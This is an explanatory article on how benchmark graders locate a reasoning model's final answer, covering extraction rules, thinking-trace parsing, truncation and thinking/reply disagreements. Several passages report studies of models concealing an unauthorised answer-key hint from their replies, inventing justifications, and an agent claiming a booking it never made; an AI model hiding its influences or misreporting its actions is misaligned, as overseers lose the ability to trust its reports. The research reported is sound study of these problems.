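# How evaluators find a language model's final answer or action in a long response

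## What counts as a model's final answer

A language model is a program that continues a given text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To measure what a model can do, researchers run it on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers, and report the share it gets right. Benchmarks often hold thousands of items, so a program usually marks the responses. Marking is easy when the response is a single letter, but many current models write at length first, trying a candidate answer, dropping it, checking another and restating the result in different words. The marking program then has to identify which part of the text is the answer.

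### From prompt to score

To score one item, the evaluator's program sends the model a prompt containing the question, any answer options and often an instruction about format. The model generates a response, which is everything it writes for that prompt. Extraction picks out the part of the response that will count as the final answer. Matching compares this extracted answer with the reference answer, which the benchmark's makers consider correct. The item scores 1 if the two agree and 0 if not.

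Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, give a notation for multiple-choice tests that also fits other kinds. A model f receives a question q with options C and produces a response t = f(q, C). An extraction method s turns the response into an extracted answer, s(t). With N items and a reference answer a for each, accuracy is the share of items on which the two coincide:

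Acc(f, s) = (1/N) · Σ 1[s(tᵢ) = aᵢ]

The bracketed term equals 1 when the equality holds and 0 otherwise. Accuracy depends on s as well as f, but evaluators often don't report s when they publish a score. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) suspect in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* that this omission explains some of the gaps between published scores and the scores other people get when they try to reproduce them.

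An evaluator can easily measure how much the extraction program affects accuracy by running different programs on the same responses. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) had Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, solve the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, then ran three plausible extraction programs on the saved responses. Accuracy was 90.37%, 87.87% and 54.59%.

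Matching can fail even when extraction succeeds. A correct answer may appear as 18, $18 or 18.0, but a program that compares characters will accept only one of them. The equals sign in the formula therefore has to mean "equivalent to" in practice, and someone has to write the rules for equivalence.

Sometimes the method finds no answer and s(t) is empty, which is an extraction failure. Jo and colleagues count such a response as wrong. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) instead leaves it out of the calculation, which made little difference there because 101,977 of 102,048 responses yielded a valid score. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, reports a case where the choice matters much more. The model Gemma-4 gave only two readable outputs in 1,000, both correct, so its accuracy is 100% if the failures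 are left out and 0.2% if they count as errors.

A misreading occurs when the extraction method returns an answer other than the one the model settled on. Unlike a failure to extract any answer, it leaves no visible gap. It can cause a correct response to be marked wrong, or a wrong one to be marked right if the program picks up a correct candidate that the model had considered and rejected. An accuracy figure measures only how often the recorded answers were right, not whether they were the answers the model settled on.

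People can usually identify a model's final answer. Molfese and colleagues had four annotators read responses and write down the intended answer, or mark that there was no valid one. On the 200 responses that all four read, their average pairwise agreement, corrected for chance, was 98.5 out of 100. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and wrote no more than 512 tokens per response, so people may agree less often on today's much longer outputs.

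### The parts of a response

A reasoning model's response normally has a thinking trace, in which the model works on the problem, followed by a reply to the user. Special tokens usually separate the two. In the format that OpenAI (2025) documents for its gpt-oss models, every message has a channel label. The thinking trace is in the "analysis" channel and the reply is in the "final" channel. If a user asks for 2 + 2, the model might note in "analysis" that this is simple arithmetic, then write "2 + 2 = 4." in "final".

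A response can also contain a tool call, a structured request to run a function. To look up the weather in San Francisco, a gpt-oss model names the weather function and supplies the city in JSON, a machine-readable text format. It then outputs a token that signals the surrounding software to stop generation and run the function. OpenAI's models can make tool calls while they are still reasoning.

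The harness is the software that runs the model on tasks, passes its actions to an environment, such as a database or a website, and records the outcome. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* divides this work between an "agent harness", which lets the model act, and an "evaluation harness", which runs the tests and grades them.

### Scoring by option probabilities

For some years, evaluators could score multiple-choice tests without extracting an answer from the model's text. At every step, a language model assigns a probability to each token that might come next, and an evaluator can read those probabilities directly. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) used this method for its benchmark, MMLU, which has 15,908 four-option questions across 57 subjects. Each prompt ends with "Answer: ", and the evaluator takes the most probable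 of the tokens A, B, C and D as the model's answer.

Choosing the option letter with the highest probability always returns a valid option, even when the model would have written something else. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives the example of a model whose most likely next word was "Zygote", which was not an option. The original MMLU code would still give that model the point if the correct letter had a higher probability than the other three. Scores also depend on which probabilities are compared. One widely used program compared the probabilities of whole answers, letter and text together, and gave LLaMA-65B 48.8%, compared with 63.6% under the original code. It also ranked Falcon-40B above LLaMA-65B, whereas the original code ranked LLaMA-65B higher.

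Evaluators of early models had little choice but to infer an answer from the probabilities the model gave each option letter. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) explains that models such as GPT-3 followed instructions poorly, and their free text often couldn't be interpreted as a choice. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to do what users ask, solved this problem, but a tuned model may begin with "Sure!" and name its option a sentence later, so the letter probabilities at the first position may not match the answer it writes. Even when Wang and colleagues told four tuned models to give only a single letter, the option favoured by the first-token probabilities differed from the written answer in 10.2% of cases for Mistral-7B and 56.8% for Gemma-7B. *My Answer is C* (2024) also found that first-token probabilities were a poor guide to the written answer, and that using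 them was especially doubtful on sensitive questions, where models tend to refuse. By 2024, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) had models produce the letter as text.

Reasoning made the mismatch worse. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that large models do much better on arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems when they write intermediate steps first. A model that does so has not yet worked out its answer at the position where the option-probability method is applied, so an evaluator who reads the probabilities there measures the model without its reasoning. Jo and colleagues compared five open models on MMLU with and without reasoning and found gains of 3.7 to 11.8 percentage points from reasoning. These gains only roughly indicate how much lower models score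 without reasoning, because Jo and colleagues scored the non-reasoning runs by option probabilities and the reasoning runs by the best of several extraction rules.

Verma found that the older method, which reads the letter probabilities at the first position of the response, can greatly underestimate a newer model's accuracy. On 1,000 MMLU questions, a Qwen3-14B model scored 77.2% when it generated its answers as text. The same model scored 21.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing, when Verma formatted the prompt as a chat and used the older method. The gap between the two methods was 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B, so no fixed correction would work for all models.

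A related problem is that length limits set when models gave short answers can stop a reasoning model before it answers. *Beyond the greenwash* (2026), a study of whether models keep to ecologically sound decisions under pressure, at first capped responses at a length suited to a quick choice. Two reasoning models used up the limit on thinking, and about 95% of their responses contained no readable choice. Falling back on option probabilities only partly repaired the data. The study concluded that "no parser can recover an answer that was never generated". Verma saw the same problem with Qwen3-8B. With thinking mode on and a limit of 256 tokens, the model used them all on reasoning and never began a reply. It still scored 8.4%, presumably because the extraction program found some correct numbers in the unfinished thinking.

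### Three senses of commitment

When the answer can appear anywhere in a long response, an evaluator needs to define what counts as the model's final answer. At least three definitions are in use, and they can give different results for the same response.

A human reader looks for the standing claim, which is the last answer the model gave and did not take back. If a model writes that the total is 12, then corrects a missed minus sign and gives −12, the standing claim is −12.

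More often, a program takes whatever is in an answer slot, a place fixed in advance such as the last line or a box. The cybersecurity audit describes a task in which models identify attack techniques and the extraction program reads only the final line. A model may name the right techniques in its reasoning and never withdraw them, but leave them off that line, so that the slot is wrong even though the standing claim is right. Scores on this task differed by up to 40 points between prompting styles, but each style produced new responses, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the slot.

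The answer slot can also contradict the text around it. Molfese and colleagues quote a model that was asked where most Venus figurines, a type of prehistoric statuette, have been found. It wrote that most came from Europe (option A) but concluded "Answer: B. Africa". A program that reads the slot records B. A person who reads the whole response finds two conflicting claims, and under the annotators' instructions such a response has no valid answer.

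For a model that acts, commitment can mean the received action, which is what the harness passed to the environment. Anthropic gives the example of a booking agent that ends with the words "Your flight has been booked". The airline's database shows whether the reservation exists. If the agent never sent the booking request, its standing claim is that it booked a flight, but the environment received no request. A traveller cares about the reservation, but a researcher studying whether agents report their work honestly needs both the agent's sentence and the database record.

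Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models, use "commitment" differently, to mean the moment when a model's preference for an answer becomes stable. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off thinking traces after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. Confidence in the eventual answer tended to jump at a single sentence, often long before the thinking ended. The jump came after 13–23% of the thinking tokens for one Gemma model and after 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that on simple yes-or-no tasks, a small Qwen model's preference became stable, on average, 17 to 31 tokens before a program could read any answer in the text.

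These measurements concern when an answer forms rather than how a grader finds it in the text, but they do help in interpreting a thinking trace. Scalena and colleagues found that models often hedge and recheck after the jump without changing their answer, so an expression of doubt is weak evidence that a model has withdrawn a claim. Before the jump, the model in some traces was confident in other answers that it later dropped. A program that stops at the first confident statement could record one of these dropped answers. Scalena and colleagues kept only traces in which reasoning clearly improved the model's answer, so their percentages may not hold for easier questions.

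### A running example

An answer can be hard for a program to find even when the model has clearly chosen one. Suppose a multiple-choice question asks which number is not prime: (A) 51, (B) 53, (C) 59 or (D) 61. In its thinking trace, the model writes, "At first sight the answer is (B). No, 53 is prime. 51 = 3 × 17." It then replies, "The number that is not prime is \boxed{51}. The others, (B), (C) and (D), are prime."

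A human reader takes the answer to be A. The model considered B, withdrew it, found the factors of 51 and put 51, the text of option A, in a box, which is a common way to mark a final answer in mathematics. But the response never uses A as an option label, and the three labels it does use all belong to wrong answers. Simple programs disagree about which answer it gives. Jo and colleagues found the same features in real evaluations. Some models box an option's text instead of its letter, and some questions ask for the incorrect choice, so the options a model calls correct are the ones to avoid.

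## Separating the thinking from the reply, and cases where they disagree

In the running example, the words "the answer is (B)" occur only in the thinking trace. A program that searches the whole response for that phrase records B, which the model rejected in its next sentence. Removing the thinking trace first prevents this error, and it removes the part of the response where models do most of their guessing and correcting. Other errors are still possible because the boxed 51 and the three misleading labels remain in the reply.

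### How a program makes the split

A thinking trace usually sits between an opening and a closing special token, but these tokens vary from model to model. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (Lyu, Shi and Wang, 2026) tested ten models that take images as well as text, and eight of them use the same pair of "think" tags. Gemma-4 instead opens a channel named "thought", and Kimi-VL puts the word "think" between different bracket characters. A program that looks only for the common tags finds no boundary in the output of those two models.

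The gpt-oss models use message channels instead. Besides "analysis" and "final", they have a "commentary" channel for calls to the developer's own functions. An OpenAI library parses the generated tokens into separate messages, so a harness can select the reply by its channel label rather than searching for a boundary.

The server that runs the model can separate the thinking from the reply, or the harness can do it later. vLLM, a widely used server program, has a parser for each model family and returns the thinking in its own field, according to its documentation page *Reasoning Outputs*. The developers have renamed that field from "reasoning_content" to "reasoning". The old name still works for now, but a harness that relies on it will lose the thinking if the developers remove that name. EleutherAI's harness has had an option since July 2025 that strips the thinking if the user specifies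 the closing token, according to *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026). Jo and colleagues used this harness in their comparison of extraction rules.

Many failures begin with a missing opening tag. The documentation of Langertha, a client library on MetaCPAN, explains that the chat templates of DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 thinking models put this tag in the prompt. The response then contains only the closing tag, and a program that expects both tags fails to remove the thinking. NVIDIA's *Reasoning Parsing (Dynamo)* describes some parsers that treat the text as thinking from the first token and others that wait for an opening tag. The two types suit different models, and choosing the wrong one can hide the reply or expose the thinking.

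A missing closing token is harder to handle, because the program can't tell where the thinking would have ended. Two published tools treat this case in opposite ways. The code in NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_eval.adapters.interceptors.reasoning_interceptor*, part of an evaluation harness, deletes everything up to the closing token. If there is no such token, it deletes nothing, and the grader receives the unfinished thinking as the reply. Langertha treats everything after an unclosed opening tag as thinking, which leaves an empty reply. If the model in the running example had stopped after "At first sight the answer is (B)", a simple extraction rule would record B with NVIDIA's code and find no answer with Langertha's. NVIDIA's code also repeats the deletion for every closing token, so if a reply quoted the token, the code would delete everything before the quotation too.

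When the thinking is left in, an extraction rule can take an answer from it instead of from the reply. Jo and colleagues show a response from Qwen3-32B in which one of their rules, which looks for phrases such as "correct answer is", extracted an answer from inside the thinking trace. The rule missed the clearly marked final answer after the thinking because the model had put it in mathematical formatting and written out the option's text instead of its letter.

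A reply can contain reasoning even after the thinking has been separated out, because some models go on reasoning after the closing token or reason in the reply when thinking mode is off. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, call this leakage and define it as draft analysis, self-correction or thinking markers in the text the user sees. They tested 25 model configurations on 2,415 image questions, with thinking on and off. Faulty replies, counting leakage and three other kinds of fault, were more common with thinking off, by as much as 48.64 percentage points. The questions were deliberately difficult and chosen to provoke these faults, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

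Judge models could detect leakage fairly well in that study but had trouble with contradictions. Wang and colleagues compared several judges with human labels on 2,500 responses. Human annotators agreed with 98.7% of one judge's reports of leakage, but with only 48.8% of its reports that a reply contradicted itself. That judge was Hy3. An evaluator can therefore screen automatically for replies that still contain working, but can't rely on the same kind of screen to find contradictions.

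### Thinking that never finishes

The most common reason for a missing closing token is probably that the model reached its token limit. According to NVIDIA's *Evaluation of Reasoning Models*, this limit covers both the thinking trace and the final answer. The example in NVIDIA's *Remove Reasoning Traces* sets the limit at 32,768 tokens.

Jo and colleagues limited responses to 4,096 tokens to save computation, and found that the thinking had not ended in 2.8% to 6.8% of responses to MMLU questions. They attribute most of these cases to the model repeating the same passage until it reached the limit, so a higher limit would not have fixed all of them. For the unfinished responses, they used the extraction rule that had worked best overall for each model.

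| Model | Unfinished thinking (% of outputs) | What the rule looks for | Correct (%) | Incorrect (%) | Invalid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | answer phrase | 37.1 | 32.2 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.9 | answer phrase | 33.8 | 22.6 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.2 | last option letter | 42.1 | 53.6 | 4.4 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 6.7 | option letter in brackets | 26.6 | 65.7 | 7.8 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 6.8 | answer phrase | 25.5 | 19.2 | 55.3 |

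The last three columns divide up only the unfinished responses, and "invalid" means the rule found no answer. Rules that look for a phrase such as "the answer is" found nothing in 31% to 55% of these responses. Rules that accept any option letter almost always returned an answer, but those answers were right 29% to 44% of the time, compared with 53% to 60% for the phrase rules. The models also differ, so the rules may not explain the whole gap. Still, a stray capital letter in an unfinished argument is weak evidence of a choice, and random guessing on these four-option questions would be right 25% of the time.

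Unfinished responses are few, but giving them credit can affect a close comparison. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B both scored 82.1% under their best rules. Multiplying the columns shows that responses in which the model never finished thinking contributed about 1.0 point to the larger model's score and about 2.6 points to the smaller model's. If unfinished responses received no credit, the larger model would lead by roughly 1.6 points.

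A response that reaches the length limit before the model states a final answer is hard to interpret. The model may have worked out the answer and been checking it for the fourth time, in which case it had arguably solved the problem. Or it may have named three candidates and happened to mention the right one last, in which case it had not. A rule that extracts the answer by matching a pattern gives the same credit in both cases.

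### A correct string is not yet a commitment

The thinking in a finished response often contains answers that differ from the reply, and this is usually not an error. In the running example, the model drops B, and its thinking and reply both end at 51. A program that reports a disagreement whenever the two parts contain different answers will mostly count first guesses that the model withdrew.

The reverse case, in which the model withdraws a correct guess, is more tempting to count. *The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 models on 201 Japanese children's riddles, which rely on puns, number readings and the parts of written characters. For four models with usable thinking traces, the paper counts "verification failures", which are wrong answers where a correct answer appeared in the trace before the final line but the model failed to endorse it. These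 made up 48 of Grok 4's 122 wrong answers (39.3%), 48 of DeepSeek-R1's 157 (30.6%), 35 of Claude Opus 4's 140 (25.0%) and 9 of Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview's 172 (5.2%).

A grader that accepted a correct string anywhere in the response would mark all these cases correct. Grok 4's accuracy on the riddles it answered would rise from 37% to 62%, and DeepSeek-R1's from 21% to 45%. Those figures would measure how often the right answer appears anywhere in a response, which is useful to know but different from how often the model gives it as its final answer. This grading would also favour models that list many candidates, since a longer list is more likely to include the right one.

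Mizumoto and colleagues anticipate the objection that the model may have considered and rejected the correct answer. They reply that rejecting a correct answer is itself a failure to recognise it. That is a fair defence of their claim about the models' self-checking, but it gives a grader no reason to award the point, because a rejected answer is not the model's final answer.

The count is also uncertain. Mizumoto and colleagues regard it as a lower bound, because they required a literal match and so missed correct ideas expressed in other words. But literal matching can also overcount, because the answer to a children's riddle is often an everyday word, which may appear in a trace without the model proposing it as a solution. Their scores suggest that the matching sometimes overcounted. It counted 29 of Gemini's final answers as correct, while their main scoring, which considered what each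 response said, counted 22.

### Replies that switch answers

A real disagreement arises when the thinking ends at one answer and the reply gives another without explanation. Lyu and colleagues deliberately produced such cases by writing a false sentence at the start of the model's thinking, for example that a tennis player's shorts are blue when the picture shows black ones, and letting the model continue. They used 3,000 questions about photographs, charts and printed mathematics problems, but analysed only those that the model answered correctly both with no added sentence and with a true one, which left 24,451 responses.

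The thinking committed to the false answer in 2,914 of these. In 742 of them (3.0% of all responses), the reply still gave the correct answer. The model typically started the task again after the closing token and answered from the image. Two models, MiMo-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, accounted for 469 of these cases. The opposite switch, from a correct answer in the thinking to the false one in the reply, occurred 22 times.

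These comparisons depend on a program correctly reading the answer in the thinking. Lyu and colleagues used a rule-based extractor and checked it on the final answers, for which they also had an official classification from a more careful procedure. The two agreed on 90.7% of responses, and the 9.3% mismatch is about three times the reported divergence of 3.0%.

A fairer switch rate counts only the thinking traces that stated an explicit answer, because a disagreement could be recorded only in those. They made up 34.0% of the traces, or about 8,300. The 764 switches in both directions are 9.2% of that group, almost exactly the extractor's mismatch rate. If every mismatch had swapped the correct answer for the false one or the reverse, extraction errors alone could have produced the whole result.

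That is unlikely. In some mismatches, the extractor must have found no answer or some third answer, and these can't create a switch between the correct answer and the false one. Random swaps would also run in both directions. There were 22 switches from correct to false out of roughly 2,200 responses where an error could have produced one, which suggests a swap rate of about 1%. At that rate, the extractor would have produced about 50 switches the other way by error, far fewer than the 742 found.

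The errors may not have been random, though, because the researchers had planted a false claim in every thinking trace. The extractor could mistake that claim for the model's answer even when the model went on to reject it. The 90.7% figure was also measured on final answers, which models tend to format clearly. Nobody measured the error rate on the thinking, and it could well be higher.

The best evidence that the switches are real comes from two language models, Claude and Gemini, which separately labelled 3,000 of the responses without using the extractor. Among responses with a correct final answer, Claude judged that the thinking had built on the false claim in 14.3%, and Gemini in 14.1%. Gemini also looked for conclusions that the thinking only implied, and found that 22.7% of the traces that settled on the false answer led to a correct reply, close to the extractor's 25.5%. Switches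 are probably more common than 3.0%, because two-thirds of the traces never state an answer that a rule can find. The figure for any one model is less reliable, especially when it is based on only a few cases, such as Gemma-4's nine.

Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, used a judge model instead of extraction rules to decide whether the conclusion in the thinking matched the answer in the reply. They then repeated the test with two other judges. All three gave the same verdict on 92.3% of responses in one dataset and 94.2% in another. This agreement shows that the measurement is repeatable, but the judges could all be making the same mistakes.

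In one study, when the thinking began with a misleading passage, many correct answers contradicted the thinking. The models that best resisted the misleading text were also the least consistent between thinking and answer, even on unaltered questions. In the study's training experiments, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, raised accuracy but made answers less consistent with the thinking. Adding a reward for consistency reduced this mismatch. This may explain why a model's reply sometimes departs from its thinking without explanation, since training that rewards only the answer doesn't require the thinking to lead to it.

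### Influences that only the thinking mentions

Thinking and reply can also give the same answer but different reasons for it. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions, each with a hint pointing to a wrong option. In one hint, a professor favoured the option; in another, the option came from an answer key obtained without authorisation. From about 35,000 responses, Young selected the 10,506 in which the model chose the hinted option, then searched the thinking and the reply separately for words connected with the hint.

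| Where the hint words appear | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking and reply | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Thinking only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Reply only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

These cases matter to anyone who reads replies to find out why a model chose an option, because more than half the time the thinking showed evidence of the hint and the reply did not. They don't affect a grader who only needs the chosen option. The rate ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash, and it also depended on the hint. Models usually mentioned the professor in both the thinking and the reply, but tended to leave the unauthorised answer key out of the reply.

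An omission isn't necessarily concealment, because many of the replies were a single letter, which left no room for a reason. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 replies in this sample contained a hint word. The thinking traces, by contrast, had a median length of more than 4,000 tokens, and some of the search words, such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", could easily occur in that much text for unrelated reasons. The short replies and long traces both add cases to the "thinking only" row. But Young also found some traces in which a model planned what to leave out, and some replies with an invented justification. In one such reply, DeepSeek-R1 supported the hinted option with a medical mechanism that appeared nowhere in its thinking.

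Truncation also adds cases to the "thinking only" group. About 6.5% of the responses reached the token limit, which could have cut off a mention of the hint in the reply. Young reports that 65.6% of these fell into the "thinking only" group, compared with 47.4% of the rest. The two percentages can't both describe this sample, because their weighted average is 48.6% and the group's overall share is 55.4%. The effect is small regardless. Even if every truncated response belonged to the group, removing them would lower its share only to about 52%, which is consistent with Young's estimate that truncation changes the share by at most 3 points. For Step-3.5-Flash, which reached the limit in 27% of cases, the same calculation lowers the share from 94.7% to about 93%.

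It can be hard to say what a model settled on, as one of Young's examples shows. On an anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash reasoned that option A was correct, noticed that the supposed answer key listed C, decided to go with C, and replied with that letter. A grader should record C, since the model chose it in both its thinking and its reply. But the thinking also shows that the model took A to be the correct answer.

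### Which part should count

The strongest argument for basing a capability score on the reply is that the reply is what the model delivers. Wang and colleagues ignore any separate thinking, both when they grade correctness and when they look for faults. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers not to show the raw thinking to users. Once the model has written a message in the "final" channel, developers should also drop the earlier "analysis" messages from the next turn. The reply is then the only record of the answer that either the user or the model can consult. Counting the reply is also practical because a reply is short and usually contains one answer, while most of the thinking traces in Lyu and colleagues' study contained no explicit answer.

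Counting the thinking makes more sense when the question is what the model considered or what influenced it. In Young's sample, only the thinking mentioned the hint in 55.4% of cases, so a monitor that read only the replies would have missed those mentions. Neither part mentioned the hint in another 11.8%. Safety researchers must similarly decide whether to count the thinking when a model works through a harmful request there and then refuses it in the reply. When a response was cut off, the thinking is the only evidence, but an answer taken from it is a guess about what the model would have said. Evaluators should report such answers separately from those that models actually gave.

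The third option is to mark the item invalid, which suits a response that has no reply or whose reply makes two incompatible claims, a case extractor models also have difficulty with. This option works poorly when a clear reply disagrees with the thinking, because such disagreements are far more common in some models than in others. Evaluators decide separately how invalid items affect the score.

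The choice can change a model's measured accuracy considerably. By Lyu and colleagues' counts, MiMo-VL-7B's replies were correct on about 71% of the questions with a planted falsehood. In 290 responses, the thinking stated the false answer but the reply gave the correct one. If the answer in the thinking took precedence, those responses would count as wrong and the figure would fall to about 59%. Excluding them as invalid gives about 67%. Gemma-4 switched in this way only nine times, so all three policies give it a figure between 94% and 95%.

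## Finding the answer with text patterns

After choosing which part of a response to read, an evaluator needs a program that finds the answer in it. Most such programs use regular expressions, which describe patterns of characters, such as the words "answer is" followed by a capital letter from A to D. The program searches the text for a match and returns the part the expression marks for extraction, in this case the letter.

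These extraction rules are fast, cost almost nothing and always give the same result for the same text. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* still uses them to score multiple-choice tests, but uses a language model to grade free-text replies to medical questions.

### The main rules, applied to the running example

The simplest rule looks for a fixed phrase, such as "answer is" or "Answer:", and returns the option letter that follows. Another rule takes the last option letter in the text, because conclusions usually come at the end. For mathematics, a common rule returns the contents of the last LaTeX `\boxed{}` command. A cascade tries several rules in order and stops at the first one that finds a match.

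In the running example, the model chose option A, the number 51. The rules return the following:

| Rule | Whole response | Reply only |
|---|---|---|
| Letter after "answer is" | B | nothing |
| Letter after "Answer:" | nothing | nothing |
| First letter in parentheses | B | B |
| Last letter in parentheses | D | D |
| Contents of the last box | 51 | 51 |

None of them returns A. The box comes closest, since a program that also has the list of options can match 51 to A. But a program that compares "51" directly with the reference answer "A" will mark the response wrong.

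A cascade of patterns doesn't necessarily do better. One that looks for "answer is" and falls back to the last letter returns B from the whole response and D from the reply. Putting the box rule first would return 51, but could cause errors on other responses, such as one that boxes an intermediate result and then states the choice in words.

### First match or last match

When a pattern matches several passages, the program has to choose one. A multiple-choice scorer published on Weights & Biases, a platform for tracking machine-learning experiments, takes the first letter from A to F that follows "Final Answer:". If a response gives "Final Answer: B" and later corrects it to "Final Answer: A", the scorer records B. Jo and colleagues designed their rules to take the last match so that a model can correct itself.

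Taking the last match causes a different error when a model gives its answer first and then explains why the other options are wrong. This is why the last-letter rule returns D in the running example. Last match is probably safer for a thinking trace, where early candidates are often guesses, but first match may work better for a short reply that opens with the answer.

An older procedure, from *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling, Fang and colleagues, 2023), combined the two. It kept the last three non-empty lines of a response, split them at phrases such as "answer is", and took the first match in the last piece. From "The answer is 18 eggs, or 1.5 dozen", it returns 18, whereas a rule that takes the last number would return 1.5. But it first checked for phrases such as "we cannot determine" and recorded "No answer!" if it found one, so a response that ended "Although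 we cannot determine each price, the answer is 12" would have counted as having no answer.

Questions that ask for the incorrect option cause errors whichever match the program takes. Suppose a question asks which of four statements is not correct, and the model writes, "A is correct. B is correct. D is correct. The exception is C." One of Jo and colleagues' rules treats "X is correct" as a final answer and takes the last match, so it returns D. Taking the first match would return A. Both are wrong because the model used "correct" to describe the statements it ruled out.

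### How current libraries define the rules

Evaluators rarely write every rule themselves, because evaluation libraries supply ready-made ones. In EleutherAI's harness, extraction rules are called "filters", and lm-evaluation-harness' *Filters* explains how to chain them in a configuration file. A typical chain applies a regular expression and then a step named "take_first". This step keeps the first response when the model has answered the same question several times; it doesn't choose the first match within a response. The harness can also run several chains on the same outputs and report a separate score for each.

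Small differences between patterns can change the extracted answer. The harness documentation gives two patterns for a number after "The answer is". One accepts any run of digits, full stops and commas, so from "The answer is 18." it returns "18." with the full stop attached. The other requires the last character to be a digit and returns "18". Neither matches "The answer is $18", because neither allows a dollar sign.

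Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, offers several scorers with very different standards. According to Inspect's *Standard Scorers*, "includes" checks whether the reference answer appears anywhere in the output and ignores case by default. If the reference answer is the letter A, almost any English text will pass. The "match" scorer looks for the reference answer at the end of the output by default, so it would reject the reply in the running example, which ends with "prime". A third scorer, "answer", reads what follows "ANSWER:", and Inspect's multiple-choice prompts include an instruction to use that marker.

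Libraries also differ in how they handle a rule that finds nothing. Inspect's *Scoring Policy* counts a response as incorrect if the required pattern is missing, but leaves the item unscored if a judge model's verdict is unreadable, because the judge failed rather than the model under test. The scorer on Weights & Biases raises an error instead.

That scorer can also return an answer when it should find none. Its pattern ignores case and doesn't check that the letter stands alone, so "Final Answer: cannot be determined" yields C, the first letter of "cannot". NVIDIA documents a ten-option pattern with the same weakness, which would extract E from "Answer: Europe". NVIDIA's default pattern accepts only the letters A to D, so an evaluator who forgets to widen it for a ten-option test will lose every answer from E to J.

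Some libraries search only part of the response. XTuner, a library for training models, looks for answers to GSM8K's school mathematics problems in the last 300 characters. Its "strict" rule requires four hash signs and a number, the format used in the dataset's own solutions, and its "flexible" rule takes the last number. According to a comment in the code, 300 characters is a safe approximation for 300 tokens, but English text of that length usually has far fewer tokens. A model that adds a long closing remark could therefore push its answer out of range. XTuner uses these rules in reinforcement learning, so an extraction error can penalise the model for a correct answer.

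The same benchmark can require different answer phrases in different libraries. The original prompt for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, requires models to finish with "the answer is" and a letter, while EvalScope's *MMLU-Pro* requires "ANSWER:" and a letter. A rule written for one version may not match responses to the other.

### Five rules on five models

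Jo and colleagues measured how much the choice of rule affects scores. They tested three Qwen3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and two 8-billion-parameter models that DeepSeek trained on outputs of its larger R1 model. Two of their five rules came from EleutherAI's harness, one followed a recommendation by Qwen's developers, and two were their own improvements:

- **strict-match** looks for "The answer is" and a few similar phrases.
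- **flexible-extract** looks for an option letter in parentheses near the end.
- **instructed-format** adds an instruction to the prompt, asking for the letter in an "answer" field, and then looks for that field.
- **answer-is-correct** extends strict-match with variants such as "X is correct" and "X should be the answer".
- **last-extract** takes the last capital letter that stands alone.

The strict rule can reject a correct answer even when the response uses the required phrase. The pattern that Jo and colleagues print captures nearly all the text after the phrase on that line. It extracts both the letter and the explanation from "The answer is (A) because 51 = 3 × 17.", so an exact comparison with "(A)" fails.

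The last-extract rule can return a letter that wasn't used as an option label. In one response from Qwen3-32B, it took the letter C from a unit of measurement in the option's text. The rule can also be right by accident. If the reply in the running example had ended with "A prime has exactly two divisors", the rule would have returned A because of the first word.

On MMLU, the ranking of the models changed with the extraction rule. Qwen3-8B came first under strict-match and flexible-extract, and Qwen3-14B came first under answer-is-correct and last-extract. Qwen3-32B, the largest model, did not come first under any of the four rules.

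Jo and colleagues take the largest model's low ranking as a sign that the rules distort the results. That is plausible, but larger models don't always score higher. The changes in the models' order from rule to rule are stronger evidence, because a model's ability can't depend on how someone reads its responses. The paper's text ranks R1-Llama-8B above R1-Qwen3-8B under answer-is-correct, which is doubtful because the tables give R1-Qwen3-8B 77.6% under that rule and R1-Llama-8B at most 64.8% under any rule.

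The researchers then repeated the test on MMLU-Pro and GSM8K. For MMLU-Pro, they also tried the harness's own rule for that benchmark. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Rule | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | R1-Llama-8B | R1-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | strict-match | 15.3 | 13.0 | 15.7 | 6.8 | 10.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | flexible-extract | 47.2 | 47.1 | 47.1 | 38.0 | 41.3 |
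| MMLU-Pro | instructed-format | 52.6 | 59.5 | 45.8 | 38.7 | 49.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | answer-is-correct | 68.4 | 65.2 | 64.2 | 37.6 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | last-extract | 66.8 | 63.4 | 62.0 | 42.2 | 45.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | harness's own rule | 72.1 | 69.4 | 64.6 | 43.3 | 58.3 |
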